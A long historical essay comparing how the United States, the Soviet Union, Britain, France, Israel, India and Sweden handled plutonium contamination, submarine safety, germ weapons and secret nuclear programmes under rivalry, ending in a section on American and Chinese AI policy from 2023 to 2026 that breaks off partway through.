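To make plutonium, operators irradiate uranium fuel in a reactor and then dissolve it in acid. Dissolving the fuel releases radioactive iodine gas, which collects in the thyroid gland, and leaves an intensely radioactive liquid. The most dangerous form of the gas, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days. After cooling for 16 days, the fuel still contains a quarter of its original iodine-131, and after 90 days it contains about 0.04%. A government in a hurry could therefore get each batch of plutonium about ten weeks sooner by accepting about 600 times as much iodine-131.

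The United States began making plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, in late 1944. According to ACHRE, a federal committee that investigated radiation experiments, the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine by the end of 1947. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) In 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the army. Its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and by 1949 longer cooling and better filtering had cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

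Voters were not responsible for this, because they knew nothing about it. Civilian control may have helped, but so may the American monopoly on nuclear weapons at the time.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. On the night of 2 December, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, and they turned off the scrubbers that normally cleaned the gas. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the short cooling time was meant to imitate the Soviets, whom the Americans presumed to be less careful. This "Green Run" released about 7,800 curies of iodine, twice the predicted amount, and a later estimate was 11,000. The weather kept the cloud near the ground. Two of the officials responsible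 later disagreed about whether Hanford's contractor or the Air Force had decided to go ahead.

Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk from the Green Run "negligible" but reported that the plant's safety staff would resist repeating it. The Green Run is notorious because it was deliberate, but it accounted for only about 1% of the iodine Hanford released in the 1940s.

The Soviet Union started its first production reactor at Mayak, in the southern Urals, in June 1948. The plant soon ran out of storage for liquid waste and poured it into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total release at 2.75 million curies, about 95% of it between March 1950 and November 1951. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that a survey in the summer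 of 1951 found severe contamination, and that in September the plant began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet.

The people living along the river got help more slowly. Officials banned the use of river water in Metlino, the nearest village, in August 1951. The other villages did not get wells until 1953 or 1954, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023). The government moved 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1960, but it never moved the people of Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres downstream. Researchers later found 37 cases of leukaemia among the riverside population, compared with the 14 to 23 they would have expected.

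On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, an accident now known as the Kyshtym disaster. The tank's cooling had failed, and nobody noticed because radiation had prevented repairs to broken instruments. Officials evacuated about 1,100 people from the three worst-affected villages after 7 to 10 days. They left another 6,500 in place for about eight months, during which those people ate contaminated food.

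| | Radioactivity released | People affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine, 1944–47 | 685,000 curies | No reliable count | 1986 |
| Green Run, 1949 | About 8,000 curies of iodine and 20,000 of less harmful xenon | No reliable count | 1986, with most of the technical report in 1989 |
| Techa dumping, 1949–56 | 2.75 million curies | 124,000 exposed, including 28,000 in villages on the Techa | From about 1989 |
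| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | 20 million curies, about 2 million of it beyond the immediate area | 270,000 in the contaminated area, of whom 10,700 had to leave | 1976 from an exiled scientist, 1989 from the government |

(A thyroid study described in CDC's *Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project (HEDR)* followed 5,199 people, but that was a research sample rather than a count of those exposed.)

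### How alike the two plants were

The historian Kate Brown argues that the American and Soviet plutonium plants were very much alike. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *Plutopia*, she describes how each government built a comfortable, subsidised town for its plutonium workers, who "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". Richland, the town beside Hanford, had no elections and no private property. Both plants gave much of the dirtiest work to outsiders, such as soldiers, prisoners or migrant labourers, and then lost track of their health. Brown calls the contamination a disaster "by design" because most of it came from normal operations rather than accidents.

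If Brown is right about Richland, the United States didn't run Hanford democratically. Rivalry would then have made the American and Soviet programmes alike by suspending the institutions that normally distinguished the two countries, while leaving them in place elsewhere.

Brown's totals are harder to accept. Brown says each plant released about 350 million curies, nearly four times as much as the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. But Gephart (2010), in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site*, puts Hanford's releases to the air and the Columbia River at a little over 140 million curies, and Cochran and colleagues put Mayak's discharges of long-lived waste at about 123 million. Gephart also estimates that nearly 350 million curies remain at Hanford, mostly in tanks and storage buildings, so Brown may have confused waste that stayed on site with waste that escaped.

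Even the totals of 140 million and 123 million make the plants look more similar than they were. Nearly two-thirds of the radioactivity that Hanford put into the river was manganese-56, which loses half its strength in 2.6 hours and had mostly decayed before it reached towns downstream. Almost all the radioactivity released into the air was argon and krypton, which don't build up in the body. Mayak's waste was mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90, which stay dangerous for many decades. Lake Karachay held about 118 million curies of the two in 1990. Hanford's soil and groundwater held less than 0.3 million in 2009, so even allowing for 19 years of decay, the lake contained a few hundred times as much. Hanford's operators had pumped most of their comparable waste into underground tanks. (Of the 177 tanks, 67 have leaked or may have.)

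*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received much larger doses than Hanford's. Hanford also put people at risk. Gephart reports thyroid doses of 54 to 870 rad for children in the most exposed places. The thyroid study found no link between the iodine and disease, though it could have missed a small effect.

Kojevnikov (2014) reviews Brown's book in *Plutopia forever* and finds the book careful on the whole but weaker on the Soviet side. Brown could not enter Mayak's closed town, relied on books about atomic spies to cover the early years, and did not mention Zhores Medvedev, the exile who revealed the 1957 explosion.

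The two governments were similarly secretive, but the Soviet one did its own people much more harm. Regime type is one possible reason. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chose a remote site for the plutonium plant partly because an accident near eastern cities might cause a "Congressional investigation to end all Congressional investigations". The prospect of facing Congress influenced him even though Congress knew almost nothing about plutonium. It didn't make him open with the workers, though, and when the company running Hanford proposed a practice evacuation, he refused because it would break security. Other reasons have nothing to do with institutions. The Soviet Union was behind in the race and had just lost much of its industry in the war, and the Techa diluted waste far less than the Columbia did.

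The plants' secrets came out after about four decades, only about three years apart. According to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, the American government began releasing Hanford's records in 1986, after public concern and Freedom of Information Act requests. Congress then ordered the thyroid study, and in 1989 the federal government signed a clean-up agreement with Washington State. In the Soviet Union, disclosure came only after Gorbachev relaxed censorship.

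Soviet doctors, however, had been examining the Techa villagers for decades. Brown thinks they felt free to ask what the radiation had done because the state would control the answers, whereas American officials avoided the question. One source told Brown that studies had been possible, "but what if we had found something?" Officials who might have to answer to the public can avoid investigating harm for that reason.

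### Submarines

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The shipyard had tested 145 such joints with ultrasound the year before and found about 14% below standard, but had not tested the rest. Time's *Armed Forces Satisfactory or Satisfactory* reported testimony that the yard had taken on jobs "without adequate lead time".

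The U.S. Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, then set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, whose requirements a submarine must meet before the Navy certifies it for unrestricted diving. Inspectors check every part that keeps out the sea or brings the submarine to the surface. NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command, describes records that trace a component's metal back to where it was mined.

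According to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and has lost only one since. Counts vary depending on whether they include submarines that sank in shipyards or that the Navy later raised (Cox 2018, *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*). The comparison also makes SUBSAFE look a little more effective than it was, because most of the losses came before 1945. From then through 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including *Thresher*, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost four or five more by 1991.

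The one submarine the Navy lost after *Thresher* was *Scorpion*, which sank five years later, in May 1968, with 99 men aboard. The cause is still uncertain, and Navy officials have said that SUBSAFE, the safety program created in response to *Thresher*, would not have saved it. But *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy had postponed the work and shortened the submarine's last overhaul because it wanted more submarines at sea to meet the demands of the Cold War.

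The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines, so raw totals would be misleading. The fleet sizes here are approximate:

| To the end of 1991 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines built | About 170 | About 240 |
| Sank at sea and never returned to service | 2 | 3 (*K-8*, *K-219*, *Komsomolets*) |
| Share of those built | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Deaths in those sinkings | 228 | About 100 |
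| Of these sinkings, how many came after 1968 | 0 | 3 |
| Reactor accidents known to have killed people | 0 | At least 3 |

Over the whole period the two navies lost nuclear submarines at almost the same rate. (The Soviet rate would be higher if it included *K-429*, which sank in shallow water in 1983, killing 16 men, and was later raised.) The American losses all came early, but that could be luck. If the Soviet Union had about 60% of the submarines and both navies were equally safe, there would be about a 22% chance that all three later sinkings would be Soviet ($0.6^3 \approx 0.22$).

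The reactor accidents are better evidence. In July 1961, *K-19* lost the coolant for one of its reactors during an exercise in the Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling, so the crew built a system out of spare pipes. Eight men died of radiation within weeks. *K-27* had a fatal reactor accident in 1968, and in 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten. Ten years later, *Contamination from Nuclear Wastes in the Arctic and North Pacific*, an American congressional study, still found serious problems with Russia's refuelling vessels.

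Admiral Hyman Rickover, who oversaw the safety of American naval reactors, held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He also had support in Congress, which intervened when the Navy tried to retire him in 1953. This gave him unusual independence, whereas Soviet engineers who delayed a submarine had no legislature to appeal to. Rickover had this independence before *Thresher* failed, which helps explain why the failure began in the submarine's pipework, which he did not control, rather than in its reactor.

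### Germ weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons after the Second World War, and neither told its citizens much about the risks. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria off San Francisco to see how a cloud would spread over a city. A hospital patient there died of an infection with one of the species, though it is still disputed whether the test was responsible.

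On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. It asked for nothing in return from the Soviet Union, which American officials believed had its own germ programme.

Nixon had good military reasons for giving up germ weapons. Germs take days to work, depend on the wind and may spread to one's own side, so commanders had little use for them in battle. The United States could already answer any biological attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons are also cheap, and further American research might have shown poorer countries how to build weapons that threatened American cities. But Nixon was giving up a weapon that might have worked. The arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker, in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes Pacific trials in the 1960s which suggested that germs could be effective over huge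 areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

Domestic politics also favoured renouncing germ weapons. In March 1968 some 6,000 sheep fell ill or died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. The incident drew attention to both the chemical and germ weapons programmes. Congress held hearings, while protesters attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing germ weapons let Nixon look like a peacemaker while giving up little.

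The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its programme. The treaty provided for no inspections. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a civilian drug industry. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

If germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, they added little to the Soviet one too, so the nuclear balance doesn't explain why the two governments chose differently. Mistrust might explain it, since some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Soviet scientists also wanted money to catch up in molecular biology, which the armed forces would provide. Those motives could exist in a democracy,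 but an illegal industry of that size would be much harder to hide for nearly twenty years where legislators approve budgets and employees can talk to newspapers.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, and at least 66 people died. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

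The Soviet government responded mainly by moving anthrax production to a remote and much larger plant in Kazakhstan. The move made another leak less likely to kill city dwellers, but it also let the country make more weapons.

### Starting and correcting

The governments differed more in how they corrected these programmes than in how readily they started them, though the Soviet government also sometimes learned from harm. Mayak stopped most of its dumping in the Techa within months of the 1951 survey. Soviet officials could act quickly when they knew about a danger and the remedy didn't interrupt production, but they were slow to act for villagers who had nobody to complain to.

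The United States corrected problems most fully after outsiders learned of them. *Thresher* was the most important case, because the Navy could not hide the deaths of 129 people and because the remedy required a military sacrifice. The Navy's submarines had to stay in shallower water at the height of the Cold War. Renouncing germ weapons was a much smaller sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence that domestic institutions can resist race pressure. The *Scorpion* case shows that this pressure regained influence once attention had moved on.

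Wealth, rather than regime type, could also explain the difference, since the United States could better afford to keep submarines in dock and waste in tanks. Britain is a partial check on this, because it was a democracy but was short of money and rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a plutonium reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The release was far smaller than Mayak's. Within days the government had banned the sale of milk from the surrounding farms, and it never restarted either of the site's two plutonium reactors. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a softened account of the inquiry, because he feared that the full report would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets. The public could not read the full report until 1988.

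## Democracies that built nuclear weapons in secret: France, Israel and India

Elected leaders in France, Israel and India hid much more than Macmillan, who kept part of one accident report from the British public. They took their main decisions about nuclear weapons without telling their parliaments. This is a problem for the domestic argument, because legislatures and voters can only restrain programmes they know about. By contrast, Sweden, a democracy within easy reach of Soviet forces, spent over a decade publicly debating whether to build a bomb, then gave up the idea.

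Most scholars have argued that states build nuclear weapons in response to foreign threats. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares this security explanation with two others. In the domestic politics explanation, laboratories, officers or politicians want a bomb to help their own budgets, careers or elections, and a foreign threat gives them an excuse to ask for one. In the status explanation, leaders believe that an important modern state has nuclear weapons, much as leaders of some small, poor states believe they need a national airline. International rivalry overrode domestic politics only if the security explanation accounts for most of the decision to build a bomb. It did not if, for example, a prime minister wanted one mainly to become more popular.

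Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a decision to build a bomb and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. Almost any country had some threat to point to during the Cold War. A more informative test is whether a programme started when the threat appeared and sped up when it grew, and whether leaders consulted the people responsible for defence.

| | Who decided | Whom they left out | Where the money came from | What parliament heard |
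|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1954–58 | A few ministers, officers and atomic officials | Parliament | Defence funds passed to a civilian agency | Hints from 1956, and a bill for a nuclear force only after the 1960 test |
| Israel, from 1955 | The prime minister and a few aides | Generals, most ministers, parliament | Mostly fund-raising outside the budget | In 1960, that the reactor was peaceful |
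| India, 1972–74 | The prime minister, a few advisers and scientists | The armed services and senior defence and foreign officials | Existing budgets, with no separate item | In 1974, that the explosion was peaceful |
| Sweden, 1954–68 | The government and parliament | The public, on some details of the research | The defence research budget | An open debate over whether to build a bomb |

### France

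In 1952 French deputies approved a five-year plan for atomic energy prepared by a junior minister, Félix Gaillard. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the plan was mainly a remedy for France's energy shortage, but it would yield 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, in theory enough for six to eight bombs. Communist deputies proposed a ban on military use, which the others voted down. Parliament therefore knew it was leaving open the option of building a bomb, but did not know when governments began to pursue that option.

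Sagan writes that in December 1954 the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, decided to start secret nuclear weapons research inside the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the civilian atomic energy agency. The agency's own history, CEA (2025), describes this step a little more cautiously, as the launch of a decision-making process and the creation of a Bureau d'Études Générales, or general studies bureau. Mendès France lost office two months later. In May 1955, under the next government, the defence ministry authorised a transfer of funds to the CEA to develop a prototype weapon.

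Guy Mollet's government, which took office in early 1956, had promised not to seek nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, 2006). By July Mollet was telling the National Assembly only that France would not explode a bomb before 1961. On 30 November, according to a chronology on the hobbyist website Sonicbomb, the CEA and the armed forces ministry signed an agreement to carry out a test, and a secret committee to oversee the work followed within a week. Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed the order to build and test a bomb on 11 April 1958. Four days later he lost a vote in the Assembly and resigned.

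Six prime ministers held office between December 1954 and Charles de Gaulle's return to power in June 1958. The Fourth Republic's parliament could bring down a government almost at will, and it repeatedly did so over North Africa and the budget, but never over the bomb. Officials stayed on as ministers changed. Pierre Guillaumat, who had run the CEA since 1951, became de Gaulle's armed forces minister. Frequent changes of government may even have helped the programme, since no minister had to defend it for long.

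The change of constitution in 1958 made little difference to the timetable. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* records that Gaillard's government had already chosen 1960 for the test, and that on 22 July 1958, seven weeks after de Gaulle took over, France settled on the first quarter of 1960. The bomb exploded at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960. The preparations were public by then, and the United Nations General Assembly had asked France in November 1959 not to go ahead. Later in 1960 de Gaulle's government put a bill for a nuclear force to parliament, using a procedure that passes a bill unless a majority votes to dismiss the government, and opponents could not find that majority.

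The usual security explanation for the French bomb is the Suez crisis of 1956, which came after the decisions of 1954 and 1955. France is said to have learned that it could not rely on the United States when Washington used economic pressure to make Britain and France abandon their invasion of Egypt, while Moscow threatened them with nuclear weapons. Sagan adds that Britain already had the bomb and had to withdraw anyway, so it is unclear what a French bomb would have changed.

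Sagan also compares France with West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and Sweden, which faced a comparable Soviet threat and had as much reason to doubt American promises, but did not build bombs. The comparison is a bit unfair, because West Germany and Italy had accepted treaty limits on nuclear weapons and France had not, and the other countries are much smaller than France. Still, the Soviet threat alone does not explain why France built a bomb and these countries did not.

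Status explains France's program better. The five-year plan's stated purpose was to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years' time. De Gaulle told President Eisenhower that a France without world responsibilities would be unworthy of itself. He showed little fear of a Soviet attack during the Berlin and Cuban crises. When a strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

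The Suez crisis may well have sped up the French programme, which officials had begun for other reasons. The agreement to carry out a test came only weeks after the ceasefire in Egypt, under a prime minister who had at first opposed the bomb.

### Israel

Suez also helped Israel, which had joined the attack on Egypt. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister and defence minister, had ordered a secret study in 1955 of how Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. The task went to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old head of the defence ministry's staff. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace how Peres turned a small French research reactor, agreed in principle in September 1956, into a large one at Dimona in the Negev desert that could produce plutonium for a bomb. France and Israel signed the full agreement in October 1957, when the French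 cabinet had already lost a confidence vote and was waiting for its successor.

Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed, and shipped it from surplus British stock. Norway asked Israel to promise to use it peacefully, and kept the sale quiet because it could hurt Norway's standing in the Middle East. Israel, France, Norway and Britain, all democracies, therefore had a part in the secret.

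In Israel, very few people knew the whole plan. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019) describes the project as "a nondemocratic state within a democratic state". Ben-Gurion bypassed the generals, almost all the ministers, oversight by the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and the normal budget. Most of the early money came from fund-raising outside the state budget. Peres later admitted that this way of working was improper and possibly illegal.

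Eisenhower guessed that Dimona might cost between $100 million and $200 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. American officials did not know who had paid. They worried that American aid, or tax-deductible gifts to charities, had helped to pay for the reactor. When the American secretary of state asked the French foreign minister about the financing, the minister replied that he assumed the money came from the United States.

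Israel's secret came out through the Americans. In September 1960 the American ambassador asked about a large building site during a helicopter tour, and an Israeli treasury official made up the answer that it was a textile plant. On 8 December American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. A second report that month stated more directly that the site was for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024) published that report, after it was declassified, in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*.

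On 21 December Ben-Gurion finally told the Knesset about the reactor, in answer to a question from a member of his own party. He said it would have a capacity of 24,000 kilowatts, serve only peaceful purposes and be open to foreign students, according to JTA's *Ben-gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor; Stresses Peaceful Purposes* (1960). By then, American spies had given their government a more accurate account of Dimona than Ben-Gurion gave the Knesset. Levi Eshkol, the next prime minister, repeated the assurance to the Knesset in 1964 (Eshkol (1964), in *Israel's Position on the Middle East Arms Race*). Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

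Israel's leaders did have some debate about the nuclear project in private. In the summer of 1962 Ben-Gurion called together a few senior politicians. Peres wanted the army to move towards nuclear deterrence, while Yigal Allon and Israel Galili wanted to keep relying on conventional forces. Ben-Gurion refused to give the nuclear project more money and approved a new armoured brigade instead, though he let work on Dimona continue and ordered missiles from France. These few politicians were a real check on the project, but the people they answered to did not know what they were discussing.

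Of the three countries, Israel fits the security explanation best. Its neighbours refused to recognise it, it had fought them in 1948 and 1956, and it had no formal ally. Sagan suggests it may be the clearest case of a state seeking the bomb against a conventional threat. The timing of its first weapons supports this, since Israeli scientists hurriedly assembled two or three devices in the crisis before the June 1967 war.

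Even so, external threat does not fully explain Israel's decisions. Allon and Galili saw the same enemies as Peres but came to a different conclusion. Cohen also thinks that Israel drifted towards deploying weapons in 1968 and 1969 because the defence establishment kept working and the ailing Eshkol never asked the cabinet for a formal decision. That seems to fit Sagan's domestic explanation better than one based on external threat.

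### India after China's test

Unlike France and Israel, India argued about the bomb in public first. China had beaten India in a border war in 1962, and on 16 October 1964 it tested a nuclear weapon. Eight days later Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, said on national radio that 50 atomic bombs would cost under 100 million rupees, or about $21 million. His estimate left out the reactors and the plutonium plant. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a bomb on moral grounds and because India was too poor.

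According to Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), members of Shastri's own Congress party demanded a bomb at a meeting in early November. On 27 November an opposition party introduced a motion in the lower house of parliament calling for India to make nuclear weapons. Supporters quoted Bhabha's figures to Shastri, and other members complained that an official should not be making such statements at all. One pointed out that India was importing food on credit. The government defeated the motion, but Shastri now said that India should develop nuclear devices for peaceful uses. He did not say whether work had begun.

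Shastri compromised with Bhabha's supporters by allowing a classified project to bring India within six months of being able to set off a nuclear explosion. The explosion was supposedly for jobs such as digging harbours, but a device built for that is hard to tell from a bomb. Bhabha and Shastri both died in January 1966, and Vikram Sarabhai, who took over the atomic programme, stopped the preparations.

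India carried out its first nuclear explosion ten years after China's first test, a delay that is hard to reconcile with the security explanation. In 1965, American intelligence estimated that India could test within one to three years. China threatened to open a second front during India's war with Pakistan that year, and in 1966 it fired a nuclear-armed missile. A state that felt it had to answer China could have rushed to build a bomb or sought protection from a nuclear power. India did not rush, and it never consistently sought protection, partly because it wanted to stay out of the Cold War alliances.

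### The explosion of 1974

Indira Gandhi, prime minister from 1966, approved a nuclear explosion with a very small group of advisers and scientists. Sagan reports that the defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody had asked the armed forces what they would do with a nuclear weapon. The army engineers who dug the shaft at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, were told it was for a "seismic experiment", and villagers were told the men were looking for oil.

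The public learned of the explosion on the day it happened, 18 May 1974, and the government called it peaceful. Gandhi said afterwards that it had needed no new money in the budget. The United States put the cost at $10 million to $20 million, but nobody could really check because the atomic energy programme mixed civilian and military work so thoroughly.

Sagan considers India the strongest evidence that domestic politics can drive nuclear decisions. At the time of the explosion, the economy was in recession, railway workers were on strike and Gandhi's popularity was at its lowest point. In a June poll of literate adults, nine in ten of those who knew about the explosion said they were proud of it, and support for Gandhi had risen by a third in a month. Defence officials were also excluded from the decision, which suggests that military need was not the main consideration.

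Sarkar's dates weaken part of this argument. Gandhi made the decision in 1972, soon after defeating Pakistan in war and winning state elections, when she hardly needed a political boost. The scientists had planned the explosion for February 1974, but one shaft collapsed and another filled with water, so it coincided with the railway strike in May only by accident. Sarkar puts more weight on the new friendship between the United States, China and Pakistan, which had alarmed Indian leaders, and on the death in 1971 of Sarabhai, who had been the scientists' main obstacle.

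So the threat probably mattered more than Sagan allowed. But the relevant threat was one that had changed in 1971, rather than the Chinese bomb of 1964. It still doesn't explain why India, after showing that it could make a nuclear explosion, spent fifteen years without a formal programme to turn the device into a usable weapon.

### The tests of 1998

India's next steps were slow as well as secret. According to *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, the prime minister waited until the spring of 1989 to authorise work on weapons, despite a report that Pakistan already had at least three nuclear devices. During a crisis with Pakistan the following winter, the weapon's developers still had not shown their prototype to the air force that would have to drop it. Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, finds that India could not deliver a nuclear weapon reliably until 1994 or 1995,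 and blames secrecy, which kept out people who could have made the programme work faster. Leaders maintained the secrecy because they feared that foreign governments would press them to give the programme up.

India announced five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, less than two months after Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government took office. Few people knew the date in advance, but voters had more warning than in 1974, because Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on a promise to equip India with nuclear weapons. This time the government said openly that it had tested weapons, and parliament debated the tests before the end of the month.

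The change of government explains the timing of India's May 1998 tests better than any new danger does. China had had the bomb for 34 years, and Pakistan had been able to make one for about a decade, although Pakistan tested a longer-range missile that April. But more than one party had wanted to test. An earlier Congress government prepared a test in 1995 and dropped the plan after American satellites spotted the work. A treaty banning all nuclear tests had opened for signature in 1996, and Indian officials feared that they would soon lose the chance to test. Although Sagan argues that nuclear tests had stopped bringing prestige abroad by the 1990s, they were popular in India.

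### Sweden

Sweden belonged to no alliance, and its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly asked for them. The governing Social Democrats split. Their women's organisation publicly opposed building a bomb in 1956, while the prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards it. In 1958 parliament postponed the decision and paid only for research into protection against nuclear attack. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

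Sweden also kept some of its nuclear weapons research secret. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that scientists had continued to study weapon design until 1972 under the heading of protection. A government inquiry cleared them of breaking parliament's rules, but most Swedes had openly debated whether to have a bomb without knowing how far the work had gone.

Neutrality does not obviously explain why Sweden gave up on a bomb. If countries build nuclear weapons for security, a country with no ally needs them more than others do, as Swedlund's supporters argued. Opponents replied that a bomb would make Sweden a target and ruin its reputation as an advocate of disarmament. But India, which was also non-aligned and campaigned for disarmament, built one.

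Expected Western protection does more to explain why Sweden did not build a bomb. Swedish leaders privately counted on American help in a war, and a government commission confirmed in 1994 that they had secretly prepared to receive it. The expected help made a Swedish bomb less necessary. But if protection alone decided the matter, France, which had a public guarantee through NATO, would have been less likely to build a bomb than Sweden, which had only an unspoken one, yet only France built one.

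Cost may have mattered most, because of who could object to it. By the 1960s Swedish officers could see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships, and many lost interest. Something similar happened in Israel in 1962, when the politicians who spoke for conventional forces got a brigade. In India in 1974 nobody consulted the armed services, so they had no chance to object. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a bomb fares worse when the people who would lose money to it take part in the decision.

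Sweden, a democracy close to a powerful rival, debated building a bomb and decided against it, but other democracies would not necessarily do the same. Farago (2025) warns the United States against relying on norms or democratic institutions alone to stop allies from seeking a bomb as the nuclear threats they face grow.

### Secrecy and safety

In France, Israel and India, the checks that the domestic argument relies on barely operated. But the leaders sometimes had reasons for secrecy other than hiding from rivals or saving time in a race. Cohen and Burr think that Israel aimed the secrecy around Dimona mainly at the United States, which might have pressed France to stop helping. Indian leaders in the 1990s also worried about foreign pressure. Washington would probably soon learn anything a parliament knew. Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of race pressure than it first appears, because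 the government these leaders most wanted to hide their programs from was friendly or neutral.

A decision to build a weapon is also not a decision to neglect its safety. Israel kept the nuclear cores of its weapons apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, and civilians rather than soldiers looked after the cores. It would have taken hours to put a weapon together. Israel adopted this arrangement to honour a promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region, and because Ben-Gurion had wanted them under the prime minister's control. It made an accident or a hasty launch less likely all the same. On the second day of the war of October 1973, when the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked for preparations for a possible nuclear demonstration, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused at the urging of other ministers. (Dayan may already have taken some steps of his own.)

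India did not make its weapons ready for military use until 1999, so it too ran little risk of an accidental launch. The risk might have been larger if its government had decided during the 1990 crisis to use a weapon that no pilot had trained with.

The French record is less reassuring. France tested its first bombs in Algeria, where it was fighting a war to prevent independence, and the people living downwind had little say in the French government's decisions. On 1 May 1962, an underground test there accidentally released a radioactive cloud over the spectators, including two French ministers.

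Secrecy removes one source of pressure to improve safety. In the United States, officials grounded or repaired some dangerous weapons only after Congress and newspapers found out about them, and nobody outside a secret programme can apply that pressure. Secrecy also makes a good safety record impossible to confirm. International inspectors have never monitored Dimona. The Indian scientists who ran the 1974 explosion reported that it had released no radioactivity into the air, but no independent body checked their claim.

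## United States and Chinese rules on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments publish most of their AI policy, apart from the military part. This makes it easier to follow than the main nuclear decisions of France, Israel and India, which those countries made in secret and historians had to reconstruct decades later. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had passed a national law written for frontier AI. The American government has relied on presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies. China has binding regulations for AI services offered to the public, and guidance for most other risks.

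| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October: President Biden orders developers to report on their largest models | August: rules for public generative AI services take effect |
| 2024 | August: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the government test their models | September: first AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 2025 | January: President Trump repeals Biden's order. July: AI Action Plan | August: "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. September: Framework 2.0 |
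| 2026 | June: order on voluntary early access. September: accord with companies. October: AI task force. November: chip rule | July and November: officials promise to speed up an AI law. September: Framework 3.0 |

### American policy

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. His administration also tightened controls on selling advanced chips to China that month, so it required safety reports even while it took the rivalry seriously.

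Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which made global dominance in AI the main goal and called for cutting "red tape". The plan also directed agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the federal testing programme began under Biden and continued under Trump.

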